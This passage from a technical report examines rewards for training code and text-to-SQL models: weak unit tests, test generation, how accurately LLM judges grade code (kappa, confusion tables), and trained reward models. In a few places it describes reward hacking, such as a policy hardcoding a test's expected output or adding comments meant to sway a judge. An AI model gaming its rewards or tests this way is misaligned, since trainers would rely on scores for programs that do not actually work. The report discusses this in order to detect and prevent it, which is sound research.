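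Zhang's result is compatible with the large losses from faulty SQL references, because a weak test set still rewards correct programs, while a faulty reference can penalize them. That difference explains only part of the gap, since the studies also used different models and tasks. Zhang's results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short programs, and a stronger policy or a longer run might find more ways to exploit weak tests.

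A trainer can find weak test sets before training starts. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Problems with higher counts also tended to produce more false positives in training (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives.

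### Generating better tests

Ye, Liu and colleagues automated the repair in *Themis*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference. Their system has a language model write two programs for each problem. One generates test inputs, including edge cases and large inputs that expose slow code, and the other checks that each input obeys the limits in the problem statement. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs, so the language model doesn't have to work them out.

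Ye and colleagues used TACO, where about 40 percent of the problems have five tests or fewer. They had language models write wrong solutions and measured how many the tests caught. The original tests caught 89.3 percent and the best Themis tests caught 95.6 percent, so the Themis tests missed less than half as many. A reduced set of about 20 tests per problem caught 94.7 percent. The reduction relied on wrong solutions produced in the same way, so the smaller set may catch fewer of a real policy's mistakes.

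They then trained four policies with 7 billion parameters. The scores are averages over three programming benchmarks:

| Policy | Untrained | Original TACO tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

The paper lists the first Themis average as 56.7, but the scores in that row average 53.9. The better tests themselves added 0.8 to 1.8 points. The gain of 3 to 5 percent that Ye and colleagues report compares trained policies with untrained ones.

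Weak tests caused a different problem on KodCode, a collection of machine-generated exercises. Rewards quickly approached 1, so most groups had uniform rewards and the policy had little to learn from. Its average score fell from 57.2 before training to 56.7. Removing easy problems and those with too few tests raised it to 57.7, and adding Themis tests to the remaining problems raised it to 58.8.

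### Repairable errors and persuasive code

A test's errors depend on its inputs. Suppose a program should return the second-largest number in a list, and its only test gives it 3, 9, 4 and expects 4. A program that returns the last number passes every time, so anyone can reproduce the error, and adding a test with the input 4, 9, 3 removes it. Until someone adds that test, the wrong program keeps earning the full reward. Zhang points out that such errors don't average out over training as random ones can.

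Comments and tidy formatting don't affect whether a program passes a test, but a comment claiming that the program handles every case might influence a judge. A policy can still exploit tests by writing a program that returns 4 for the input 3, 9, 4 without solving the problem. More test inputs make this harder, especially if the policy can't see them.

A judge might catch some of the errors that tests miss. It could see the missing DISTINCT in C whatever the database contains, if it has a correct reference or understands the question. It could also notice an answer written directly into the code, a sort that treats times as text, or an algorithm too slow for inputs larger than those in the tests. Zhang found that strong judges could usually spot the small policy's false positives without running the code, but were much worse at spotting their own.

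Whether adding a judge improves the reward also depends on how many correct answers it rejects. Suppose 5 of every 100 accepted queries are wrong, as the *SpotIt* sample suggests. A judge that catches all 5 but also rejects 10 percent of the correct queries would remove nearly twice as many correct queries as wrong ones. A trainer can measure how often the judge rejects wrong and correct answers by collecting programs that passed the original tests, running them on better tests, and comparing the judge's grades for those that pass and those that fail.

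## Measuring a judge's accuracy on code before training

A trainer can test a judge on a few hundred of the policy's own queries before using the judge's grades as rewards. The trainer independently determines which queries are correct, has the judge grade them, and compares the results.

### Collecting and labelling queries

The queries should come from the policy as it is when training starts, with the same prompt and sampling settings. It helps to collect them in the groups that GRPO will compare, such as eight answers to each question. Public collections of buggy code are convenient, but their bugs may be easier or harder to spot than the policy's own mistakes.

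Running the queries, ideally on several databases, separates correct ones from wrong ones. The trainer also has to check the tests and reference solutions. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) started with 460 programming problems and dropped 86. For 59 of these, the supplied solution failed the problem's tests. For the other 27, an empty function or one that only returned a fixed value passed the tests.

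Running a query doesn't show whether it is Good or Bad, so people who know SQL have to read the queries and grade them by the judge's definitions, without seeing the judge's grades. If two people do this separately, their disagreements show where the definitions are unclear, such as whether a query with two missing brackets is Good or Bad.

Rechecking only the queries where the judge and the experts disagree saves time, but then any correction can only make the judge look better. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) avoided this bias by rechecking every label in a study of 90 patches (changes to existing code) written by AI agents. They changed eight labels from "wrong" to "correct" and three from "correct" to "wrong".

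### The five-by-five table

The next step is to count how often each expert grade occurs with each grade from the judge. Here is an invented example with 100 queries:

| Experts' grade | Judge: Excellent | Judge: Good | Judge: Above average | Judge: Bad | Judge: Very bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Good | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above average | 6 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
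| Bad | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Very bad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 |

The judge agrees with the experts on the 66 queries along the diagonal. The trainer should look first at the Excellent column, where 8 of the 30 queries are wrong. Six of those 8 each contain one logical error, like query C, which counts orders instead of customers. The trainer should then look at the correct queries with low grades. The judge graded five of them Very bad, perhaps because, like query A, they look different from the reference. Mix-ups between Bad and Very bad matter much less.

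Some of the agreement is luck. If the judge handed out the same number of each grade at random, it would still match the experts on about 22 percent of the queries. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.66 − 0.22) / 0.78, or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

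Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so grading an Excellent query Very bad costs no more than grading it Good. Weighted kappa counts the steps between the two grades:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed distance / average distance by chance)

In the example, the judge's grades are 0.62 steps from the experts' on average, and chance would give 1.64, so weighted kappa is about 0.62. If the judge had graded the five correct queries Good instead of Very bad, the agreement would still be 66 percent and plain kappa would hardly change, but weighted kappa would rise to 0.71. (Another version squares the distances, which penalises distant disagreements even more.)

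Defining agreement loosely can make a judge look much more accurate. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compares GPT-3.5's ratings of code with a human's on 200 problems. Weighted kappa was 0.64 when ratings up to three points apart counted as agreement, and 0.38 when the limit was one point. With five grades, even a one-step tolerance would treat a query that can't run as equal to a correct one.

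Weighted kappa is useful for comparing judges, but it can't replace the table. It gives the same weight to grading query C as Excellent and grading a Good query as Bad, because both are off by two steps, but only the first error gives a wrong query the full reward.

### When correct queries are rare

A judge's verdicts also become less reliable when the policy seldom succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct queries and 10 percent of wrong ones. This is what happens with 1,000 queries:

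| Share of queries that are correct | Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted | Share of accepted queries that are correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.14 |

The judge assesses 90 percent of the queries correctly in every row. But when only 1 percent of the queries are correct, eleven of every twelve it accepts are wrong, because wrong queries far outnumber correct ones.

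If GRPO samples queries in groups of eight and each query has a 1 percent chance of being correct, about 92 percent of groups contain no correct query. If the judge's errors are independent, it accepts at least one wrong query in 57 percent of those groups. Training would therefore favour only wrong queries in about 53 percent of all groups.

The trainer therefore needs many wrong queries in the test sample. If the judge accepts 10 of 100 wrong queries, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate of accepting them runs from about 5.5 to 17 percent. If only 1 percent of the model's queries are correct, the share of accepted queries that are correct could be anywhere from 5 to 14 percent. The trainer should also do the calculation separately for easy and hard questions.

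### Accuracy of code judges in 2025 and 2026

Crupi and colleagues tested eight models, all now out of date, on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. The models judged the code from a description of the task, without seeing a correct solution. GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, accepted 50 percent of the wrong Java code and rejected 28 percent of the correct code. For Python, it accepted 35 percent of the wrong code and rejected 54 percent of the correct code. Its kappa was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82 percent of the correct Java code and 79 percent of the wrong code, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether the code was correct.

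Newer judges can be far more accurate, at least on SQL. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, checked a judge that was already in use at a company, along with three possible replacements. The judges saw the question, the schema, the query and the first ten rows of its result. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the original judge had flagged as faulty, and another 200 chosen at random. These are the kappas:

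| Judge | Mostly flagged queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini (the original) | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The same judge can look useless or moderately good depending on how the sample was chosen, so a trainer should report results for random and hand-picked queries separately. On the random queries, the best two judges agreed with the researchers' final labels slightly more than the researchers had agreed with each other before discussion (0.87).

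Most of gpt-4o-mini's false alarms came from a database column that contained the legitimate codes "E" and "z". The judge objected to these as "invalid grades", although the question had not asked to exclude them. Hiding the result rows from the judge raised its kappa on the flagged sample from 0.04 to 0.37, but it also raised the share of wrong queries the judge accepted from 14 to 60 percent. A trainer who tracked only false alarms would have missed that increase.

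The judges in this study chose from three labels: Faithful, Minor issue and Unfaithful. Minor issue counts as Faithful in the kappas, which hides a difference between the two best judges. Qwen tended to choose Unfaithful where Opus chose Minor issue. If Minor issue earned partial credit, the two would give different rewards despite their nearly equal kappas.

For ordinary programs, the balance between accepting buggy code and rejecting correct code varies widely. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used more than 700 Python tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted less than 7 percent of the buggy programs but rejected between 26 and 62 percent of the correct ones, depending on the tasks and the prompt. Requiring GPT-4o to explain its verdict lowered the share of buggy MBPP programs it accepted from 3.7 percent to zero, but raised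 the share of correct ones it rejected from 36 to 74 percent. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) reports more balanced errors for GPT-4.1-mini, which accepted 23 percent of wrong programs and rejected 16 percent of correct ones.

The newest results are for Claude 5.5 models, which Shen, Zhang and Wang tested in November 2026. All the wrong patches in their study had passed a benchmark's tests, so they were unusually hard to catch. Most had failed stricter tests. The judges could run code, which a later section covers. "Effort" is a setting for how much work the model does before it answers.

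| Judge | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even at its best setting, the judge accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check for something the task did not require.

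Cost matters more in training than in testing. At these prices, judging the nearly 800,000 programs in one of Li and colleagues' training runs would cost about $74,000 with Opus at medium effort or $6,000 with Haiku at high effort. Short SQL queries would cost less to judge than patches to a large code base.

*MintEval* (2026) gives a starker example of mistakes a judge can miss when it only reads the code. The task is to turn a written trading strategy into a program. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. It accepted all 55 programs by Opus 5.5 that ran but didn't follow the strategy correctly, and all 120 such programs by GPT-5.4-mini. It rejected all seven programs written for a completely different strategy, so a trainer who tested the judge only on such obviously wrong programs would have found no errors.

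### Trained reward models

The usual test of a trained reward model is whether it scores the better of two programs higher. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, built Themis-CodeRewardBench for this purpose. (Their *Themis* has no connection with the test-generation system of the same name.) It has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages and covers five qualities: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The table shows how often some of the models ranked a pair correctly:

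| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 61.3% | 73.3% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 49.6% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 56.8% | 41.8% | 30.2% |

Choosing at random would give 50 percent. The two AceCodeRM models, whose training pairs came from test results, are much better at judging correctness than speed or security. The larger one is worse at judging correctness than the smaller one, so size alone is a poor guide. The researchers trained their own model, Themis-RM-32B, on the same five qualities and partly on the same kind of data, though from different code repositories. This similarity probably contributes to its lead.

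R3-Qwen3-14B writes its score as text. Paul and colleagues found that models that do this often perform poorly because their scores are too coarse to separate similar programs. Most of the reward models also failed to distinguish programs that passed many of their tests from programs that passed all of them. That finding rests on only 37 pairs, but a five-grade reward depends on this distinction. Ranking pairs correctly is close to what GRPO needs if the pairs resemble two answers from the same group.

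### Broken code and a nearly unchanged score

Even after a judge has been tested on single queries, its average score may not reveal a serious problem. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) reports an example found while repeating an earlier evaluation. The evaluation covered 421 Python problems and three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: the original, one trained with GRPO on test results, and one trained with GRPO on a judge's verdicts.

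Fetanat had the three models write new answers. The original model's share of invalid Python stayed at 0.4 percent, but the two trained models' shares rose from 0.4 percent to 63 and 67 percent. Nearly all of the judge-trained model's invalid answers had a mismatched or extra closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The cause is unknown. Fetanat couldn't confirm that the model files and settings were the same as in the first run, so the result isn't evidence that GRPO or the judge's rewards damaged the models.

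The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, lowered its score for the judge-trained model only from 96.7 to 94.0 percent, even though two thirds of the answers could no longer run. The drop was small for two reasons. The score was Pass@32, which counts a problem as solved if the judge accepts at least one of 32 answers, so a model can score well even if most of its answers are bad. The judge also accepted 61 percent of the invalid answers, compared with 83 percent of the valid ones.

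Fetanat then added an extra bracket to between 10 and 60 percent of the original model's answers. The judge's Pass@32 changed by at most 0.24 points.

A trainer should report how often the judge accepts individual answers and what share of the answers pass a syntax check, which takes almost no computing time. Adding a bracket to a correct query is a good test of a five-grade judge, because it should lower the grade from Excellent to Good. If the grade stays the same, the judge can't be relied on to distinguish between those two grades.

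### Two calibrations that misled

Calibrating a judge means adjusting it until it agrees with known grades. A good result can be misleading if the sample is too small or of the wrong kind. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After its developers tuned the prompt on 15 directories of code, the judge gave exactly the reference grade for 80 percent of them, but for only 51.9 percent of the full set of 54 directories.

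Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the same 12 matched both times, the judge was right on only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be consistent with a true rate of about 55 to 93 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because senior engineers graded only the 15 directories and a model tuned to their grades labelled the rest. Part of the drop may come from that model's errors.

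Rewriting the grading criteria four times didn't improve the judge. Making it write its reasons before the grade, instead of after, raised its exact agreement with the expert from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. The remaining errors could be large. For example, the judge gave a program that would run out of memory under load 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the expert gave it 1.

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested a judge on enough cases, but not the kind that mattered at the start of training. The policy had to land a simulated spacecraft on the left half of a pad, and the judge read descriptions of several flights and ranked them. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98 percent of pairs with one landing on each side. But every flight in the first five training runs crashed, so the judge had no such pairs to rank.

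An untrained policy crashes almost every time, so the judge mostly had to compare crashes with each other. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, which made it hard to tell a near-landing from a violent impact. Adding these details raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74 to 78 percent, but its accuracy on nearly equal crashes stayed at 53 percent, close to guessing. In the next five runs, almost all the flights that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27 percent of flights landed, compared with 92 percent when the comparisons came from the true objective.

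The equivalent mistake in text-to-SQL would be to test a judge only on telling correct queries from wrong ones. A policy that rarely succeeds mostly produces groups like B, C, D and E, where every query is wrong and the reward depends on how the judge ranks the failures. The trainer should measure accuracy on such groups separately, and repeat the test with queries from later in training, when the policy makes different mistakes. A judge's accuracy can also change once the policy starts to exploit its errors, which a later section covers.

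### Repeats, order and rewritten queries

The remaining tests need no new expert grades. The simplest is to send the judge the same queries again with the same prompt. Shen, Zhang and Wang repeated 20 of Opus 5.5's reviews and no verdict changed, but with so few repeats the true rate of change could be as high as 16 percent.

Missing and unreadable grades need a separate count, because replacing them with a default can hide the problem. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found in *Bias in the Loop* that one general-purpose Qwen judge answered in the required format only about 44 percent of the time. In an early version of Wahi's system, an automatic optimizer deleted the grading criteria from the judge's prompt. The judge stopped producing readable grades, and the software filled in a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human grades than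 the judge's own grades had been.

If the judge grades several queries at once, the trainer can have it grade them again in a shuffled order, then one at a time, to see whether the grades change. The trainer can also test the effect of irrelevant text in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues asked a GPT-based judge to choose the better of two sets of tests, and a distracting cue lowered its accuracy from 77.5 to 62.5 percent, although the tests hadn't changed.

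Finally, the trainer can rewrite correct queries without changing what they return, by renaming table aliases, reordering conditions, adding a comment, or replacing a JOIN with an IN as in query A. The grades should stay the same. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding redundant code changed judges' verdicts even though the programs did the same thing. Small edits that do change the result, such as deleting DISTINCT or a condition on the year, should lower the grade. Putting both kinds of edit in one group shows whether the judge ranks unfamiliar-looking correct queries above wrong ones that look almost identical to the reference.

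## Training on a model's score instead of test results

Even if a judge agrees with experts, its scores may still work badly as a training reward, so the most direct evidence comes from experiments that train a policy on a model's scores and then run the code the policy writes. Most of these experiments use a trained reward model that gives a continuous score, whereas the Novo Nordisk papers prompt a general-purpose model for one of five labels.

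If a policy trained on scores does better than one trained on test results, the gain could come from:

- finer scores, which separate programs that all fail or all pass;
- fewer errors, if the tests used for comparison are weak;
- more training problems, because a model can also score programs for problems that have no tests.

A trainer needs to know whether any gain from using a model's score comes from fewer grading errors or from having more grades than pass and fail. Repairing the tests could also reduce errors, but the reward would still be only pass or fail.

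### A reward model that learned from tests

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues built a reward model for Python programs in *CodeScaler* (2026). They first trained a Qwen3 policy with 8 billion parameters on DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. They kept the programs it wrote after the first 100 steps and paired those that passed every test with those that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. They added pairs in which the worse program answered a different problem, so that a policy couldn't earn a high score with irrelevant code.

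The reward model gives each program a score, and the probability that program 1 is better than program 2 is

P = σ(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. A lead of 2 points, for example, means a probability of about 88 percent. Because its main training pairs come from test results, CodeScaler needs tests while it learns, but not when it scores new programs.

Running a program exposes a syntax error at once, but a reward model might give broken code a high score because it looks plausible. To prevent this, an ordinary piece of software extracts the code before CodeScaler sees it. The answer must contain exactly one block of code, and the code must parse. If either check fails, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is

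ln(1 + e^z)

where z is the raw score. This formula turns every raw score into a positive number, so a valid program always earns more than a broken one. Here is how it works in a group of four. The raw scores of the first two programs are the averages that Zhu and colleagues report for correct and wrong programs, and the −2 is invented:

| Program | Raw score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
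| Correct | 10.94 | 10.94 | 1.63 |
| Wrong | 3.77 | 3.79 | 0.02 |
| Wrong, with an unusually low score | −2 | 0.13 | −0.81 |
| Syntax error | None | 0 | −0.84 |

Without the formula, the program with −2 would earn less than the one that can't run. The formula corrects this order, but the gap is so small that training discourages both about equally. The typical wrong program gets an advantage near zero, compared with −0.58 under a binary reward.

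CodeScaler gives the correct program the higher score in 87.9 percent of random pairs with one correct and one wrong program. If only one program in a group of eight is correct and the scoring errors are independent, the correct program gets the highest score about 41 percent of the time (0.879⁷). This happens more often if the errors cluster in the same groups. The programs in this test came from the same policy model and the same problems as the reward model's training pairs, so accuracy on new problems may be lower.

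The 87.9 percent doesn't cover pairs of failed programs either. CodeScaler's main training pairs always contrast a pass with a fail, so it wasn't directly trained to judge which of two failures is closer to being correct, which is the only ranking that matters when every program in a group fails.

### Good tests, weak tests and no tests

Zhu and colleagues trained policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters on three collections of problems, using either binary test results or CodeScaler's score. They then ran the policies' programs on four benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs:

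| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, CodeScaler | 14B, tests | 14B, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 37.01 | 38.56 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 33.54 | 35.26 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | 35.43 | 36.07 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

Before this training, the policies scored 24.96 and 31.79. CodeScaler did better than tests in all six comparisons, by 0.64 to 4.23 points. The largest gain is partly due to a weak result for the tests on MBPP, where the 14B policy trained on DeepCoder's tests scored slightly lower than the 8B one. Leaving out MBPP reduces that gain from 4.23 to about 3.6 points.

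DeepCoder has verified tests, while language models produced the tests for the other two collections. In rStarCoder, the expected outputs come from agreement among 16 model-written solutions. CodeScaler learned from DeepCoder's tests, so on the other two collections its scores may simply have been a better guide than the tests to which programs are correct.

Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this. They trained another reward model on programs that a policy had written for KodCode's problems, labelled by KodCode's weaker tests, and used each reward model to train the 8B policy on rStarCoder's problems:

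| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Reward model trained with KodCode's tests | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Reward model trained with DeepCoder's tests | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

Both reward models give continuous scores, but the one trained with weaker tests did worse than plain test results on two of the three benchmarks, so a finer score alone was not enough to beat test results. Better tests may explain why the other reward model did better, but the two also learned from different problems and programs.

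Better tests don't explain the gain on DeepCoder as easily, because the reward model there was trained on the same tests it was compared with. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the reward model's finer scores. This is plausible, but the reward model could also have averaged out some of the tests' errors or benefited from starting as SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model already trained on other data.

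Other reward models did worse than tests on the same problems. With the 8B policy, SkyworkRM reached 29.33 and AceCodeRM 33.19, compared with 37.01 for tests. Adding CodeScaler's code extraction and reward formula to SkyworkRM raised its result only to about 32.0, so most of CodeScaler's advantage came from its training pairs. Versions of CodeScaler with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters reached 35.40 and 37.20, so only the 8B version clearly beat the tests.

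Loosening the reward model's training labels didn't help overall. When Zhu and colleagues counted programs that passed over 70 percent of their tests as good examples, the policy's average score fell from 38.56 to 37.94. The policy improved on CodeContests and Codeforces but lost almost five points on MBPP.

A language model wrote 20,000 new problems without tests, and the 8B policy was trained on these together with DeepCoder's 24,000. With CodeScaler as the reward model, the policy reached 39.60, which is 14.64 points above the untrained model but only about one point above the policy trained with CodeScaler on DeepCoder alone, so the extra problems contributed little of the gain. Training with SkyworkRM collapsed on the larger collection as the policy's answers grew very long, and the policy trained with AceCodeRM got steadily worse.

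A trainer could also have a model write tests for the new problems. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved about as much when trained with tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model as it did with ground-truth supervision. So the lack of existing tests is not by itself a reason to use a reward model.

*CodeRM-NT* by Xia, Zhang and Sun (2026) compares model-written tests with a reward model trained without any unit tests. They collect the training data by tree search, which builds programs piece by piece, trying several continuations at each point and spending more effort on those that seem promising. A language model guides the search and scores execution traces, which record what a program did as it ran. They then use these scores to train the reward model, which is smaller than the language model and grades programs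 without running them.

The results on the *CodeRM-NT* model page compare this reward with model-written tests. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Policy | Model-written tests | CodeRM-NT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 72.1 | 72.7 |

CodeRM-NT has the higher average every time, but the 30 individual results are more mixed, with 19 wins, 8 losses and 3 ties. Many of the differences amount to a few problems. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 1.5B policy's gain of 1.8 points there means it solved three more. Since a model generated the tests, the comparison doesn't show whether CodeRM-NT would beat carefully checked tests. Its small advantage could come from finer scores or from avoiding some of the tests' errors.

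### Picking the best answer and ranking the rest

Developers often evaluate a reward model by having it choose the best of several answers. Choosing well is useful when a system writes many programs and submits only the one with the highest score. But Shum, Hui and colleagues found in *SWE-RM* (2026) that this test is a poor guide to how well the model will work in training. They studied agents that fix reported issues in large code bases. Their reward models read everything the agent did and then answer YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

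Two of their early reward models, A and B, were almost equally good at picking an answer, yet only one of them was useful for training:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from picking the best answer | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training | Improved smoothly | Became unstable and collapsed |

AUC is the chance that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. CodeScaler's 87.9 percent is the same measure. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the success rate. If 60 percent of the attempts that score around 0.9 succeed, the error for those attempts is 0.3.

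A small invented example shows how the two models can pick equally well and still train differently. Two of these four answers are correct:

| Answer | Score from X | Advantage | Score from Y | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 1.13 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 | −1.13 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.2 | −0.85 |

Both scorers pick a correct answer, so they tie on that test. But training uses all four scores, and training on Y's scores discourages a correct answer and encourages a wrong one.

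Shum and colleagues conclude that both AUC and calibration matter for training. The case for AUC is easier to see, because a scorer that rates every answer 0.2 too high is badly calibrated but leaves the advantages unchanged. Miscalibration does harm when it differs between answers to the same problem, and B gave some successful attempts very low scores and some failures high ones. Since B was worse than A on both measures, the experiment can't show how much harm came from poor AUC and how much from poor calibration.

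Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over attempts at many issues, so a model can raise its AUC by giving higher scores to attempts at easy issues. For GRPO, a trainer should calculate AUC within each group of attempts at the same issue.

The final reward model, SWE-RM, was trained on attempts by several policies. Training on more attempts made its scores much more reliable, reducing calibration error from 0.481 with 500 attempts to 0.067 with 100,000. SWE-RM also needed a long context window, because with a limit of 32,000 tokens it could have scored only 12.5 percent of the attempts.

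Shum and colleagues used it to train a Qwen3 policy with 30 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, training on SWE-RM's score alone made faster progress at first than training on tests, but did less well later. The best policy used both, with these rewards for a score s between 0 and 1:

- 1 + s if the tests show that the issue is fixed;
- s if the agent finished but didn't fix it;
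- s − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish.

It fixed 54.8 percent of the issues, compared with 51.8 percent for the policy trained on tests alone. Results on four other benchmarks follow the same pattern:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
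| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A reward model with lower AUC and worse calibration | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training on SWE-RM's score alone worked about as well as training on test results. The weaker reward model in the last row did far worse, although it was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best answer.

The same caution applies to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI. In this method, an agent explores the code base and writes a list of weighted criteria for a good fix. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. With 16 fixes per issue from Qwen3-32B, picking at random solved 22.6 percent of the SWE-bench Verified issues, and picking by score solved 40.6 percent. Always picking a correct fix when there was one would have solved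 51.4 percent. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, picking by score raised the result from 39.6 to 54.2 percent.

The criteria outperformed both a judge that scored the fixes directly and tests written by an agent. They also identified possible faults, such as a missed root cause, in fixes that had passed the official tests. GPT-5 rated 54 percent of these objections useful, but it was also the judge that produced them. Raghavendra and colleagues measured how well the scores work for choosing among finished answers, so their results don't show what a policy would learn from training on the scores.

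### Scoring SQL without running it

For SQL, a reward can compare the structure of a query with that of the reference instead of running either one. Weng, Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company ByteDance, tested this in *Graph-Reward-SQL* (2025). They convert each query into a tree of operations, such as joining two tables or filtering rows. The conversion also standardizes the order of some operations, which removes many differences in wording. A small neural network then turns the two trees into lists of numbers and measures the distance d between them. The reward is

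max(0, 1 − d)

so a query with the same meaning as the reference should earn close to 1. A query with a syntax error gets −1, and one that the software can't convert into a tree gets −0.6. The missing bracket in query B would therefore cost it dearly, although the five-class definitions grade B as Good.

This reward can detect errors that execution does not. If nobody in the database is exactly 34, the conditions "age > 34" and "age >= 34" return the same rows, but their trees differ.

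Weng and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-Coder policies on Spider with several rewards, using PPO. The Spider scores below come from running each query on many versions of the database, while BIRD has only one version of each. The last column shows how well each reward separates equivalent queries from non-equivalent ones in pairs that people had checked:

| Reward | Spider, 1.3B | BIRD, 1.3B | Spider, 6.7B | BIRD, 6.7B | AUC, Spider pairs |
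|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 57.7 | 13.3 | 69.1 | 21.7 | |
| Trained reward model | 61.4 | 14.2 | 68.0 | 22.2 | 0.892 |
| Matching parts of the trees by fixed rules | 62.9 | 14.7 | 70.6 | 26.0 | 0.844 |
| Execution | 65.3 | 17.2 | 71.7 | 26.7 | 0.964 |
| Neural network comparing trees | 67.7 | 16.1 | 72.4 | 26.1 | 0.976 |

For both policies, training on the neural network's score gave better results than training on execution on Spider but worse results on BIRD, and the averages differ by only 0.65 and 0.13 points. One possible reason is that the network's training pairs came from Spider. Another is that coincidental matches are more common on BIRD because it checks each query on a single database, which would favour a policy trained on execution. Weng and colleagues also report that the network gave better average results than execution for larger Qwen2.5-Coder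 policies, with both PPO and GRPO.

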